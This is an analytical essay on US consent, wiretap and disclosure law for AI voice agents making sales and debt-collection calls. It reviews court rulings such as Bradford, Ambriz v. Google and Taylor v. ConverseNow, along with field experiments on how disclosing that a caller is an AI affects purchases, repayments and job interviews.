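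A site could have complied with the FCC's rule by listing five insurers with a box beside each, which would have taken shoppers only a few extra taps. Sellers had more to lose, because many shoppers would probably have ticked only one or two boxes. If those were the only insurers they wanted to hear from, shoppers would have lost nothing by missing the other calls. But people tend to choose names they recognise, so a small insurer with low prices might have lost customers to a large one that advertised more. The FCC did little to measure this effect. Commissioner Nathan Simington called the factual record on the one-to-one requirement "so thin" that the rule looked arbitrary.

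The rule covered only automated calls, however, so a small seller without consent could have asked an employee to phone any shopper who was not on the National Do Not Call Registry. This would have been a modest burden for a local insurance agency with 20 leads a week, but a much larger one for a company using AI agents to call thousands of people a day.

The coalition also argued that the FCC should concentrate on callers who never ask for consent, many of them overseas. The FCC told Congress in 2022 that such callers were responsible for a significant portion of unwanted automated calls, and possibly the majority. This is a fair point about priorities, since even the strictest consent form has no effect on a caller who ignores the law. But it is a weak argument against stricter forms for companies that do ask, since they are the ones a consent rule can influence.

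The coalition's victory probably ruled out its own proposal to cap the number of companies. If the FCC cannot invalidate a clear agreement to hear from two companies, it is difficult to see how it could invalidate one to hear from six. The cap otherwise seems a sensible compromise, since a shopper can read five names beside a button in a few seconds, but not 5,000. The coalition also pointed out that the FCC could ban the resale of consent separately. A requirement to display the names prominently has a better chance in court than a cap, because it bears on whether the person clearly agreed at all.

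### Written and spoken consent

The Eleventh Circuit left in place the FCC's older requirement of *written* consent for automated sales calls because nobody had challenged it in that case. A year later, the Fifth Circuit, which was free to disagree with the FCC, rejected that requirement in *Bradford*.

Radley Bradford wrote his cellphone number on a contract he signed with a Texas pest-control company. He later said he gave it in case the company "needed to get in contact" with him. The company made prerecorded calls asking him to schedule a "renewal inspection", after which it could offer to extend his contract. He scheduled inspections and renewed four times, then sued over the calls.

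Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated*, consulted the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined express consent as consent given directly, either aloud or in writing. She concluded that Congress had allowed spoken or written consent for every kind of call. This part of the decision is convincing because the statute does not distinguish sales calls from other calls.

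The other part of the decision is harder to defend. The same dictionary definition describes express consent as "requiring no inference or implication to supply its meaning". Yet the court found express consent mainly because Bradford had given the company his number. He had apparently expected appointment reminders, but the court held that this did not matter because he had not limited the calls when he gave the number and had never objected. One has to infer a good deal to treat a phone number on a contract as consent to recorded sales calls. The court noted that Bradford had also confirmed in later conversations that the company could call his cellphone. This supports the court's conclusion, but those confirmations did not mention recordings.

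A federal court in Maryland also rejected the written standard on 20 March 2026, in *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com*. Deborah Bradley had agreed to receive calls when she signed up for a dental plan by phone with a representative. Kelley Drye reports that the judge considered the FCC's interpretation reasonable but held that Congress had required only prior express consent. The court also decertified the class. Spoken consent may make such class actions harder because conversations vary from person to person, while thousands of people can sign the same form.

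Steptoe's *Moving Forward to the Past* (2026) describes *Bradford* as returning the law on consent to where it stood before October 2013. But the Fifth Circuit left the FCC's regulation in place for courts elsewhere, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*. The Eleventh Circuit could well be the next to reject the written-consent requirement. In *Gorss Motels*, it defined express permission to cover permission given "by actions or words, oral or written", and a requirement to put consent in writing looks much like consent "plus".

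The dispute matters less for lead-generation sites than it seems to, because a click can count as a signature. A visitor who presses "Calculate" may have given written consent without reading anything, while Bradley gave spoken consent in a conversation with someone who could have answered her questions. Putting consent in writing makes it easier to prove but doesn't make people more likely to understand what they agreed to.

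How well an opt-in rule protects people depends on what counts as opting in. In these cases, that included asking for a mortgage calculation, writing a phone number on a pest-control contract and saying yes while buying a dental plan. If a court treats such an act as consent to calls with an artificial voice, the FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices need consent does little for someone who has already done it. A person who understood none of this at the time must then tell each caller to stop, much as under an opt-out rule.

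### Can an AI agent ask for consent itself?

Suppose a customer has consented to calls from a pest-control company's AI agent to confirm inspections. At the end of one such call, the agent asks whether the company may also call her about its other services, and she replies, "Yeah, sure."

None of these rulings concerns consent collected by an AI agent. But neither the Fifth nor the Eleventh Circuit's definition of express consent requires a human to receive it, and websites have used software to collect consent for years. Her spoken answer might therefore be enough to authorise sales calls from the agent in Texas. Elsewhere, the company would normally need written consent. A recording of her answer might count as a signature, but the agent would first have to give the required disclosures aloud.

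Consent must come before a call, so the agent could not call strangers' cellphones to ask for permission to call them. Asking for permission to make sales calls carries some risk even during a lawful informational call. The FCC defines telemarketing by whether a call's purpose is to encourage a purchase, and a court might decide that a call made mainly to get permission for sales calls has that purpose. Asking is safer when customers call the company, since the company needs no consent to answer. An agent could ask at the end of every customer-service call.

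A recording of a customer's conversation with the agent could be better evidence of consent than a record of a click. A judge could hear what the agent asked and whether the customer sounded as if she understood. The customer could also ask the agent how often the company would call, which a web form rarely lets her do.

But people often say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and speech-recognition software could log it as agreement. The customer might also think she was talking to an employee and expect the later calls to come from one. Another problem is that an agent can respond to hesitation by rephrasing the question, mentioning a discount and asking again, whereas a web form shows a hesitant visitor the same words. The company could also compare different wordings across thousands of calls and keep whichever produced the most agreement. Courts would probably still treat the resulting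 consent as voluntary, because the customer was persuaded rather than coerced.

The company could avoid most of these problems by having the agent ask one fixed question, once, that names the company and states that an AI agent will make the calls. It could then text the customer to confirm what she agreed to and explain how to withdraw. The company would lose little by doing this unless it was relying on the agent's persuasiveness to get the consent.

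## Ambriz v. Google: consent to software that listens to calls and may learn from them

Consent to a marketing call does not settle what the company may do with the conversation, which depends mostly on wiretap laws that differ by state. The best-known cases about AI come from California and concern calls that customers made, although California's law also protects people who receive calls.

Google sells businesses a service called Cloud Contact Center AI. Its virtual agent can talk to callers, and when a call reaches an employee, the software can transcribe the conversation and suggest replies. Misael Ambriz, who called Verizon several times, alleged that Google's software kept recording and analysing after the virtual agent transferred a call to a human, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls*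 (2024).

Ambriz sued Google under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law. Section 631 prohibits tapping a telephone line, and it prohibits learning the contents of a communication in transit without every participant's consent. It also prohibits using information obtained either way, or helping someone else do any of these things. A person can claim $5,000 per violation, ten times the TCPA's basic $500, without proving any loss.

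A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Ambriz v. Google* in June 2024 because Google had acted as the agent of a telephone company. She let Ambriz amend his complaint, and the new version included calls to other businesses, such as a home-improvement chain. On 10 February 2025 she allowed the case to proceed.

### Tool or third party

Section 631 does not apply to the parties to a conversation. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California court held that a man who taped his own telephone call had not violated the section, because nobody is surprised that the other party is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the defendant listened to a call between a man and his ex-wife at her request. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the law, since the man had not known about the extra listener.

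Google compared its software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Under the **extension test**, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor is merely an extension of the business if it handles the data for that business and does not use it for itself. Under the **capability test**, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is a third party if it *could* use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

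| What the vendor does with calls | Extension test | Capability test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot use them for its own purposes | Tool | Tool |
| Could use them but does not | Tool | Third party |
| Uses them to improve its own product | Third party | Third party |

Google said its terms let it train its models on the calls only if the business using its service gave permission. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the judge applied the capability test and found that Google plausibly had the capability to use the calls, since it could use them with a client's permission. That permission would also have come from Verizon or another client, not from the person whose words Google would use.

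The wording of section 631 favours the capability test. The law prohibits using intercepted information separately from intercepting it, and the separate prohibition would add little if proving an interception already required proving use. The court in *Javier* also pointed out that the decision in *Ribas* did not depend on what the eavesdropper planned to do with the information.

The test is a crude guide to harm, though, because it treats a vendor that deletes every recording after a day much like one that trains on all of them, as long as both were able to train. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) warns that technical capability alone may expose a vendor to lawsuits. *Ambriz* does not quite establish that, because Google's terms allowed training in some circumstances. A vendor whose contracts prohibited training altogether would have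 a better defence.

### Taylor v. ConverseNow

Ambriz's case mainly concerned software that listened while people talked to each other, whereas in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) the software itself spoke with the caller. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant to order a delivery, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave it her name, address and credit card number. The voice was an AI assistant run by ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states.

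ConverseNow advertised that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" by processing millions of conversations a month. Human agents sometimes listened in to finish complicated orders, which also helped the system learn to handle similar ones.

On 11 August 2025 Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss Taylor's claims. She adopted the capability test. The complaint might have survived the extension test too, because Taylor had also alleged that ConverseNow actually used the calls to improve its product.

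ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because Taylor had spoken to nobody else. Illston answered that Taylor believed she was speaking to Domino's. ConverseNow's argument is stronger than this reply suggests. In *Ribas*, a man was talking to one person while another secretly listened, whereas Taylor was talking to the alleged eavesdropper. Her complaint depends on her not knowing whose software it was. If the assistant had introduced itself as ConverseNow's, it would be much harder to call the company a hidden third party.

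Even a party to a call can violate section 632 of the same law, which prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. ConverseNow's lawyers wrote that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor was complaining about her address and card details, which people can reasonably expect to stay private.

Neither *Ambriz* nor *Taylor* established that a vendor broke the law. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

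### Rulings since then

Another federal court in California adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca* in November 2025. Invoca's software turned customers' calls to businesses into searchable transcripts and reports for those businesses, according to Farley and Saladrigas (2026) in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*.

Capability makes a vendor a third party but does not prove that the vendor intercepted anything. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about a website's chat feature because the evidence showed, at most, that the vendor could read the messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown (2025)). Interception should be easier to prove in cases about AI voice agents, which must process speech as it arrives in order to reply.

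Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, predicted a more serious problem, that the mere capability to misuse data might not count as the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that a woman whose website activity had been recorded could not sue there without showing such an injury.

The evidence for a collapse is mixed so far. In July 2026 a California court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about AI features in Gmail and other Google services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed. But an Illinois federal court held in January 2026 that secretly listening to a telephone call was enough of an injury to sue over, because it resembled a long-recognised invasion of privacy. Plaintiffs can also sue in state courts, where the requirements may be looser.

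The Illinois case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, still failed. The plaintiff sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, over RingCentral software that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The Act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found that AI analysis was essential to the "AI-powered business communications platform" RingCentral sold. Similar marketing language had counted against ConverseNow in California.

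The court distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted conversations to target advertising. A vendor that trains on one client's calls to improve a product for other clients may fall between those cases and the one before the court, since training supports the service but the call would work without it.

Businesses have also won on the meaning of older telephone terms. In a case reported in July 2026, a California federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-centre contractor, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises other defendants to check whether their call centres use any traditional landline or cellular equipment. AI agents run on servers, so their makers could try the same argument. The judge in *Ambriz*, however, read section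 631 more broadly and refused to limit it to landlines.

SB 690, a California bill amending the privacy law, is unlikely to have ended these cases. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* describes it as a limit on lawsuits about online tracking, not telephone calls.

### How recorded calls become a sales agent

"Improving the product" can mean more than fixing transcription errors. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) used recordings to try to build an AI agent that could sell the way a company's best salespeople did.

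They sampled about 1,000 calls and separated the top sellers' calls from the average sellers'. They used about 40 of the best to write a description of the job and the sellers' style. They then examined around 40 calls on each of several topics, collecting product facts, common objections, persuasive techniques and ways to close a sale. They put all of this, along with sample dialogues, into written instructions for a Google speech-to-speech model.

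If a customer objects to the price, the instructions tell the agent to stress long-term value and mention promotions. If a customer hesitates, they tell it to point out that the customer can cancel during a trial period.

The researchers fine-tuned the model itself only later, on 50 questions and answers about the product and a dozen well-handled objections. A company that promised not to "train models" on its customers' calls could therefore follow most of this method without technically breaking its promise. Deleting the recordings afterwards would not remove the sales tactics drawn from them.

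To test the agent, an actor played a cooperative customer, a sceptical one who haggled, and a frustrated one. A human seller and the AI agent each handled every scenario. Seven evaluators, who did not know which calls the AI had handled, scored the calls from 1 to 5 on 22 criteria. The AI matched the humans at introducing itself and explaining the product, but did worse at handling objections and steering towards a sale.

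The agent had been letting customers take over the conversation, so the researchers revised its instructions to put less emphasis on politeness and added examples of steering people back to the subject. They also made booking an installation its explicit goal. Its scores for handling objections and driving the sale rose by roughly 20 percent, though it remained slightly behind the human in the hardest scenario.

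The paper is weak evidence about sales to real people. It describes one human call and one AI call for each scenario, and the actors had no money at stake. The evaluators may also have guessed which agent was the AI, because the first version sometimes read out list markers such as "Point number two". The paper is more useful as evidence that a business could try the same thing with only a few thousand recordings and access to a commercial speech model.

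Kaewtawee and colleagues do not discuss whether the customers had agreed to this use of their calls. A customer might reasonably object to helping build a better negotiator for the other side. One argument for not asking is that human salespeople also learn from every customer, and no single call contributes much. But a salesperson does not keep a recording that may contain card numbers, or apply what they learned to thousands of simultaneous calls.

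### Three separate permissions

A person might agree to receive a company's calls but not to be recorded, or might agree to a recording for settling disputes but not for building a sales agent. US law treats these permissions very differently.

| Permission | Federal law | State law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To receive the call | The TCPA requires consent for most machine-voice calls; live sales calls are opt-out | States can add stricter rules |
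| To record or analyse it | The Wiretap Act requires one party's consent, which can be the company's own | Most states also require one party's consent; California and roughly a dozen others generally require everyone's |
| To use it to improve the agent | No general requirement of separate consent | Usually none, but in California a vendor's ability to do this can make it a third party |

Most lists also count Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington as all-party states, but lists vary because some states have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations. A company calling cellphones often cannot tell which state someone is in, so the safe course is to ask everyone for consent.

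One-party consent does not protect a company that intercepts a call in order to commit a separate crime or tort. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a lawsuit over an AI notetaker, argues that breaking California's privacy law counts as such a wrong. The argument seems somewhat circular, since the recording itself would be both the interception and the separate wrong. If courts accepted it, though, federal law would in effect require all-party consent wherever state law does.

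Some kinds of voice analysis require more than consent to record. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint, a measurement of the voice that can identify a person. In June 2026 a federal judge let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims against Meta continue, but did not decide whether the company had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). A company whose agent only transcribes speech would probably not need such a release, but it might if the agent recognises returning customers by voice.

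Suppose Nadia, who lives in Fresno, California, has signed a form allowing a roofing company to make sales calls to her cellphone with an artificial voice. Its AI agent calls, records her without saying so, and takes her card number for a deposit. The agent's maker keeps the recording to improve the product it rents to other roofers. The call complies with the TCPA, but the recording may violate section 632, because she gave financial details. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build* that section 632.7 covers cellphone calls whether or not they are confidential, so the recording may violate that section too. Under the capability test, Nadia could also sue the maker as a third party. In a one-party state, the roofing company's own consent would normally be enough for both the recording and the maker's use of it.

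If the agent begins by saying that the call "will be recorded" and Nadia stays on the line, she has probably consented to the recording, but nobody has told her about the agent's maker or its plans. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court in July 2026, the plaintiff rang a Chipotle restaurant, heard that notice and gave her card details to SoundHound's voice agent. She argues that the notice did not tell her that a separate AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes.

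The parties in *Ambriz* are having a similar dispute. In June 2026 Google moved to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside providers record and assist with calls (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The plaintiffs responded that Google could not rely on consent derived from other companies' policies (MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026)). Google filed its reply on 10 September (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026)), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

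If callers saw or heard those disclosures, Google has the better argument about listening, because liability under Section 631 depends on whether they consented, regardless of which company asked them. But a caller who agrees that a provider may "assist" with a call has not clearly agreed that it may use the call to build a better product.

Section 631 may not protect that distinction. In *Taylor*, Illston explained that using a call is unlawful under the section only if the vendor first tapped or intercepted it unlawfully. Someone who validly consents to a vendor's listening may therefore have no claim under section 631 when the vendor trains on the conversation, unless a court decides that the training made the listening unauthorised. The roofing company would be in an even stronger position if it ran its own agent, announced the recording and trained on it without an outside vendor. Other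 privacy laws might require it to disclose the training, but disclosure would not let Nadia accept the call and the recording but refuse the training.

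## Field experiments with automated sales and collection callers

The case for treating AI voice agents differently from salespeople depends on people caring whether a machine is calling. Researchers have tested this in businesses by randomly assigning customers, borrowers and job applicants to a human or automated caller, or to a machine that does or does not identify itself as one. Much of the evidence comes from Asia, and most of the sales and collection calls used software older than today's language models. None of the experiments compared people who had agreed to a machine's call with people who had not, so they provide only indirect evidence about consent.

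### Disclosure in sales calls

Recorded messages have a poor record of persuading people. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes an experiment, published in 2012, in which automated calls neither raised turnout nor won votes for a candidate. Each call cost about five cents, so a campaign could still afford to make many.

In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested callers that could respond. Human workers or chatbots made highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, offering to renew their loans. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the renewal terms attractive. The chatbots predate callers built on large language models.

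Bots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When bots disclosed at the start that they were bots, purchases fell by about 80 percent.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot gave curt answers and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Hang-ups did not explain the drop. Since the bots were just as competent whether or not customers knew, Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a subjective bias against machines. It was smaller among customers who had used AI before.

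The drop in sales was also smaller when the disclosure came later. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes timing as one of the things the researchers varied. Late disclosure probably preserves sales because the customer has already heard the pitch from what seemed to be a human. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have required disclosure at the start of the call.

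A second experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with a truck-sharing platform whose automated dispatcher called 11,000 drivers. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was automated made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond.

The two results are not directly comparable because one measures purchases and the other measures responses. The drivers also had more reason to listen, since they already used the platform and the bot was offering them work, whereas the loan customers were hearing a sales pitch.

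Xu and colleagues also gave some bots interjections and filler words such as "um". These raised the response rate by more than 5 percent, the length of conversations by about 25 percent and drivers' stated willingness to take an order by about 10 percent. They helped even when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot. Drivers were also more likely to reveal information to bots that used these words. A company could therefore comply with a disclosure rule and still win back much of the lost trust through the design of the voice.

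Disclosure may do even less against cloned voices. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with an automated partner. People trusted the partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, and the researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI weakened this effect. This null result comes only from a game, but it is a reason to treat cloning as a separate problem from undisclosed AI.

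### Debt collection in China

Choi and colleagues studied calls asking people to repay overdue debts to a large online lender in China. The lender's AI caller had a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay, a request for more time or a denial that the debt existed, and answered from a script, so it could adapt during a call only in ways planned in advance.

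The researchers compared it with human callers in two ways. The first, which covered more than a million cases, used the lender's rules for assigning debts to callers. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left almost always stayed with the AI, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be much like borrowers who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold can be attributed to the caller.

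The second was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Human callers handled half of them throughout. The AI called the other half on days 2 to 5, and humans took over from day 6.

The table shows how much less the lender had collected from the AI groups, in percentage points of the overdue amount. The researchers discounted later payments at 24 percent a year, roughly the interest rate on the loans.

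| Days overdue | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI on days 2–5 only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | About 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised experiment, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5 and shrank to 2 by day 10, after humans had taken over. The early figures for small debts are harder to interpret because the lender also used AI first for about 80 percent of the debts just above the threshold.

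Records of the first call each borrower answered suggest why the AI did worse. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human as on the AI in the first ten seconds, but conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, adjusted for time of day. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI. Borrowers who promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI, even though the human callers also counted promises to pay the next day.

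Human callers made 29 percent more calls per borrower on the first day, but the shorter time between their calls is estimated to account for less than 2 points of the 9-point difference on day 2.

The early AI calls also seem to have done lasting damage. About 60 percent of borrowers called only by humans missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the AI had called first. A smaller difference remained a year later. Weekend calls and calls by inexperienced staff also brought in less money at first, but those gaps closed within days or largely faded. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact from an AI may be uniquely damaging. They add that even the weaker human callers did far better than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same harm.

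The study also supports the cost argument that Congress heard in 1991. Human callers called less often as the small debts aged, but the AI kept calling each borrower who still owed money almost twice a day for a year, or roughly 700 attempts over a debt of $42 or less. After the researchers subtracted callers' salaries, the AI roughly matched humans on small debts but still did worse on the total value of larger ones. Companies may therefore first automate calls about debts or sales worth too little to justify a person's time, where automation can also add the most calls.

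When a borrower shouted or objected to the calls, the software could not categorize the reply and ended the call with the same kind of closing words it used after loud background noise. A modern language model would probably understand the complaint.

### Job interviews with a choice of caller

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, to test a voice agent built on a large language model. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, the AI agent interviewed others, and a third group could choose between them. The agent, "Anna AI", said at the start that it was an AI, and a human made every hiring decision. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications, of which 53,660 went directly to a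 human or to the AI.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received job offers, against 8.70 percent of those assigned to humans, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month. They found the AI less natural but were about as willing to recommend the firm, and fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent against 6 percent). Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

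Judging by the transcripts, one reason for the better results is that the AI covered more of the required topics on average. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of the paper describes the AI's interviews as more consistent than the human recruiters' but still responsive to each applicant.

The participants had applied for a job and expected an interview, so the experiment is closer to a bank calling about a loan application than to a cold sales call. It shows that people will talk at length to a caller they know is a machine when they want what the call offers. Because every AI interview began with a disclosure, the experiment cannot measure the effect of disclosure.

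Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI and 22 percent a human. Only 5 percent of applicants in AI interviews ended them because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. Since the firm assigned the groups at random, many of those who talked to the AI would presumably have chosen a human if asked. People can prefer a human without objecting to a machine, and few people walk out of a job interview. Still, the gap between 22 and 5 percent is a reason not to treat staying on the line as agreement, and it supports asking people beforehand.

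The applicants' choices also show that asking people separately about AI, an option the FCC raised in 2024, need not lead most of them to refuse. Asking can have side effects, though. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice benefited firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones. A lender that let customers refuse AI calls might likewise learn something about them from their answers and use it.

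### Newer trials in sales, surveys and persuasion

There is less evidence on how callers built on language models perform in ordinary business. In November 2025, Grabe and Lübke registered an experiment, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI agent phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half of a planned 8,000 customers would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer an earlier appointment. No results appear to be public yet.

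The registration describes a coin flip for each customer, but it also states that everyone due a call on a given day goes into the same group. If the second description is right, the trial compares about 26 days of calls, and a few unusual days could distort the result.

AI voice agents are also used for surveys. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) used an AI interviewer to put 123 questions to members of a US research panel. In an older study it cites, 24 percent of people abandoned a survey run by a fixed automated voice system, compared with 2 percent with a human interviewer. Panel members have agreed to take surveys, so their reactions are also a poor guide to how strangers would react to a sales call.

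The largest sales trial took place on websites. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, Javo (a sales agent sold by Tannenbaum's employer), or a general-purpose model with the same interface and tools. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with no agent (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 15 percent). It also matched human sales staff at 1.8 percent of the cost per conversation.

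Javo, which was trained on 4.6 million past commercial conversations, made about 22 percent more sales than the general model among visitors who engaged with an agent. This is some of the best evidence that learning from past conversations makes an agent better at selling. Kaewtawee and colleagues built their telesales agent from far fewer recordings but tested it only with actors. If customers' conversations are this valuable to sellers, getting permission to use them is harder to dismiss as a formality.

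Another trial shows that conversion rates can overstate how well automation performs relative to human agents. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes an e-commerce company that split a list of likely buyers equally between human agents and an automated system. The system's conversion rate was 89 percent of the humans' rate, but its increase over the rate among customers whom nobody contacted was only about 60 percent of the increase humans achieved.

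Together these two figures imply how many customers would have bought anyway. Let *h* be the conversion rate after human contact and *c* the rate with no contact. Then

0.89*h* − *c* = 0.60(*h* − *c*), so *c* ≈ 0.73*h*

For every 100 customers who bought after hearing from a human, about 73 would have bought without any contact. The humans added 27 sales and the automated system added about 16. Most of the purchases are therefore not evidence that people welcomed the company's calls, and the company had picked these customers because they seemed likely to buy.

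Most research on persuasion by language models uses text. In experiments described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), typed conversations with chatbots changed people's views of political candidates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, and results varied widely between studies.

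Tests of AI persuasion by voice are small. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with an AI model shifted people's opinions more than control conversations did, but only 24 people took part by voice, and they could also read a transcript.

### Whether adapting during the call makes a difference

An AI agent can outperform a recording because it has a better voice, knows more about the product or responds to what the person says. Only the last is in-call adaptation, and very few experiments isolate it. The Chinese lender's tests of software upgrades come fairly close to doing so. The company randomly divided calls between old and new versions, and the new ones were mainly better at recognising and understanding speech. Over the first five days, the fourth version collected 3 percentage points more of the overdue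 amount than the first, a gain of about 8 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared on day 6, when human callers took over both groups.

Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five experiments covering 123,946 automated calls. Statements worked better than questions, and gentle or stern voices worked better than flirtatious ones. No voice was best for everybody, and the effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came at a weekend. A company knows all of this before it dials, so the results are evidence for personalising calls from stored data rather than adapting them during the conversation.

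Developers are now training agents to adapt much further. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a collection agent that draws on a large set of real conversations between collectors and debtors and is designed to negotiate differently with different kinds of debtor. On the paper's benchmark, most existing models succeeded in fewer than 75 percent of cases. A benchmark score doesn't show how real borrowers would respond, or whether they could afford the payments they agreed to.

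Adaptation can also spare people's time. A Marketing Science Institute webinar (MSI, 2026) covered software that follows a live sales call and decides when to end it. Researchers evaluated the software on 11,627 calls by 79 salespeople at a European telecom company. They estimated that it would cut the time spent on failed calls by 54 percent and raise sales by 37 percent, because salespeople could move on to better prospects. Uninterested people would get shorter calls, but more people would be called. AI agents weaken the incentive to end calls early, because extra minutes cost the company very little.

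A cleaner test of adaptation would give everyone the same voice, offer and model, but let the agent respond freely to only half of them. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* reports a similar comparison in text, with 1,949 Americans who divided $1 between their favourite charity and a malaria charity. Some had a conversation with a language model about the malaria charity, while others read a fixed message that a model had written. A telephone version would help regulators decide whether conversations need stricter rules than recordings.

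### Prejudice or informed choice

If learning that the caller is a machine stops four out of five purchases, most of those customers evidently cared about it, which is a strong argument for telling them. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias against machines, which suggests an argument against telling them, since customers who turn down a good loan because of that bias may leave themselves worse off.

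An experiment with fundraising letters supports the idea of bias, since readers seem to have reacted more to the AI label than to the wording. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that letters written by AI and by people raised donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI was involved, even if a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it.

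A person who takes a telephone call has to answer someone. Refusing a human can be awkward, and people feel bound by promises they make to one. The Chinese borrowers seem to have felt this less with an AI. An undisclosed bot may therefore sell well partly because customers feel an obligation they would not feel towards software. If so, disclosure frees them from pressure based on the mistaken belief that the caller is human. The experiments do not show how much of the lost business came from removing this pressure and how much from prejudice against bots.

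People's reasons for refusing a sales call may not matter legally. People can refuse for a poor reason or for none, and a rule that honoured only well-founded refusals would hardly be a consent rule. But the disclosure experiments varied what people knew during a call, so they support requiring an announcement at the start more directly than requiring signed consent beforehand.

The size of the effect today is also uncertain. Greater familiarity with AI may have reduced it since 2019, while better voices have made disclosure more necessary. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes how a Brisbane radio host took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", calling about property, was an AI. Experience with AI may not help people notice. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment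 with 4,100 US adults, people who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices. That experiment also complicates the prejudice explanation, because the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether people thought the caller was an AI or a human.

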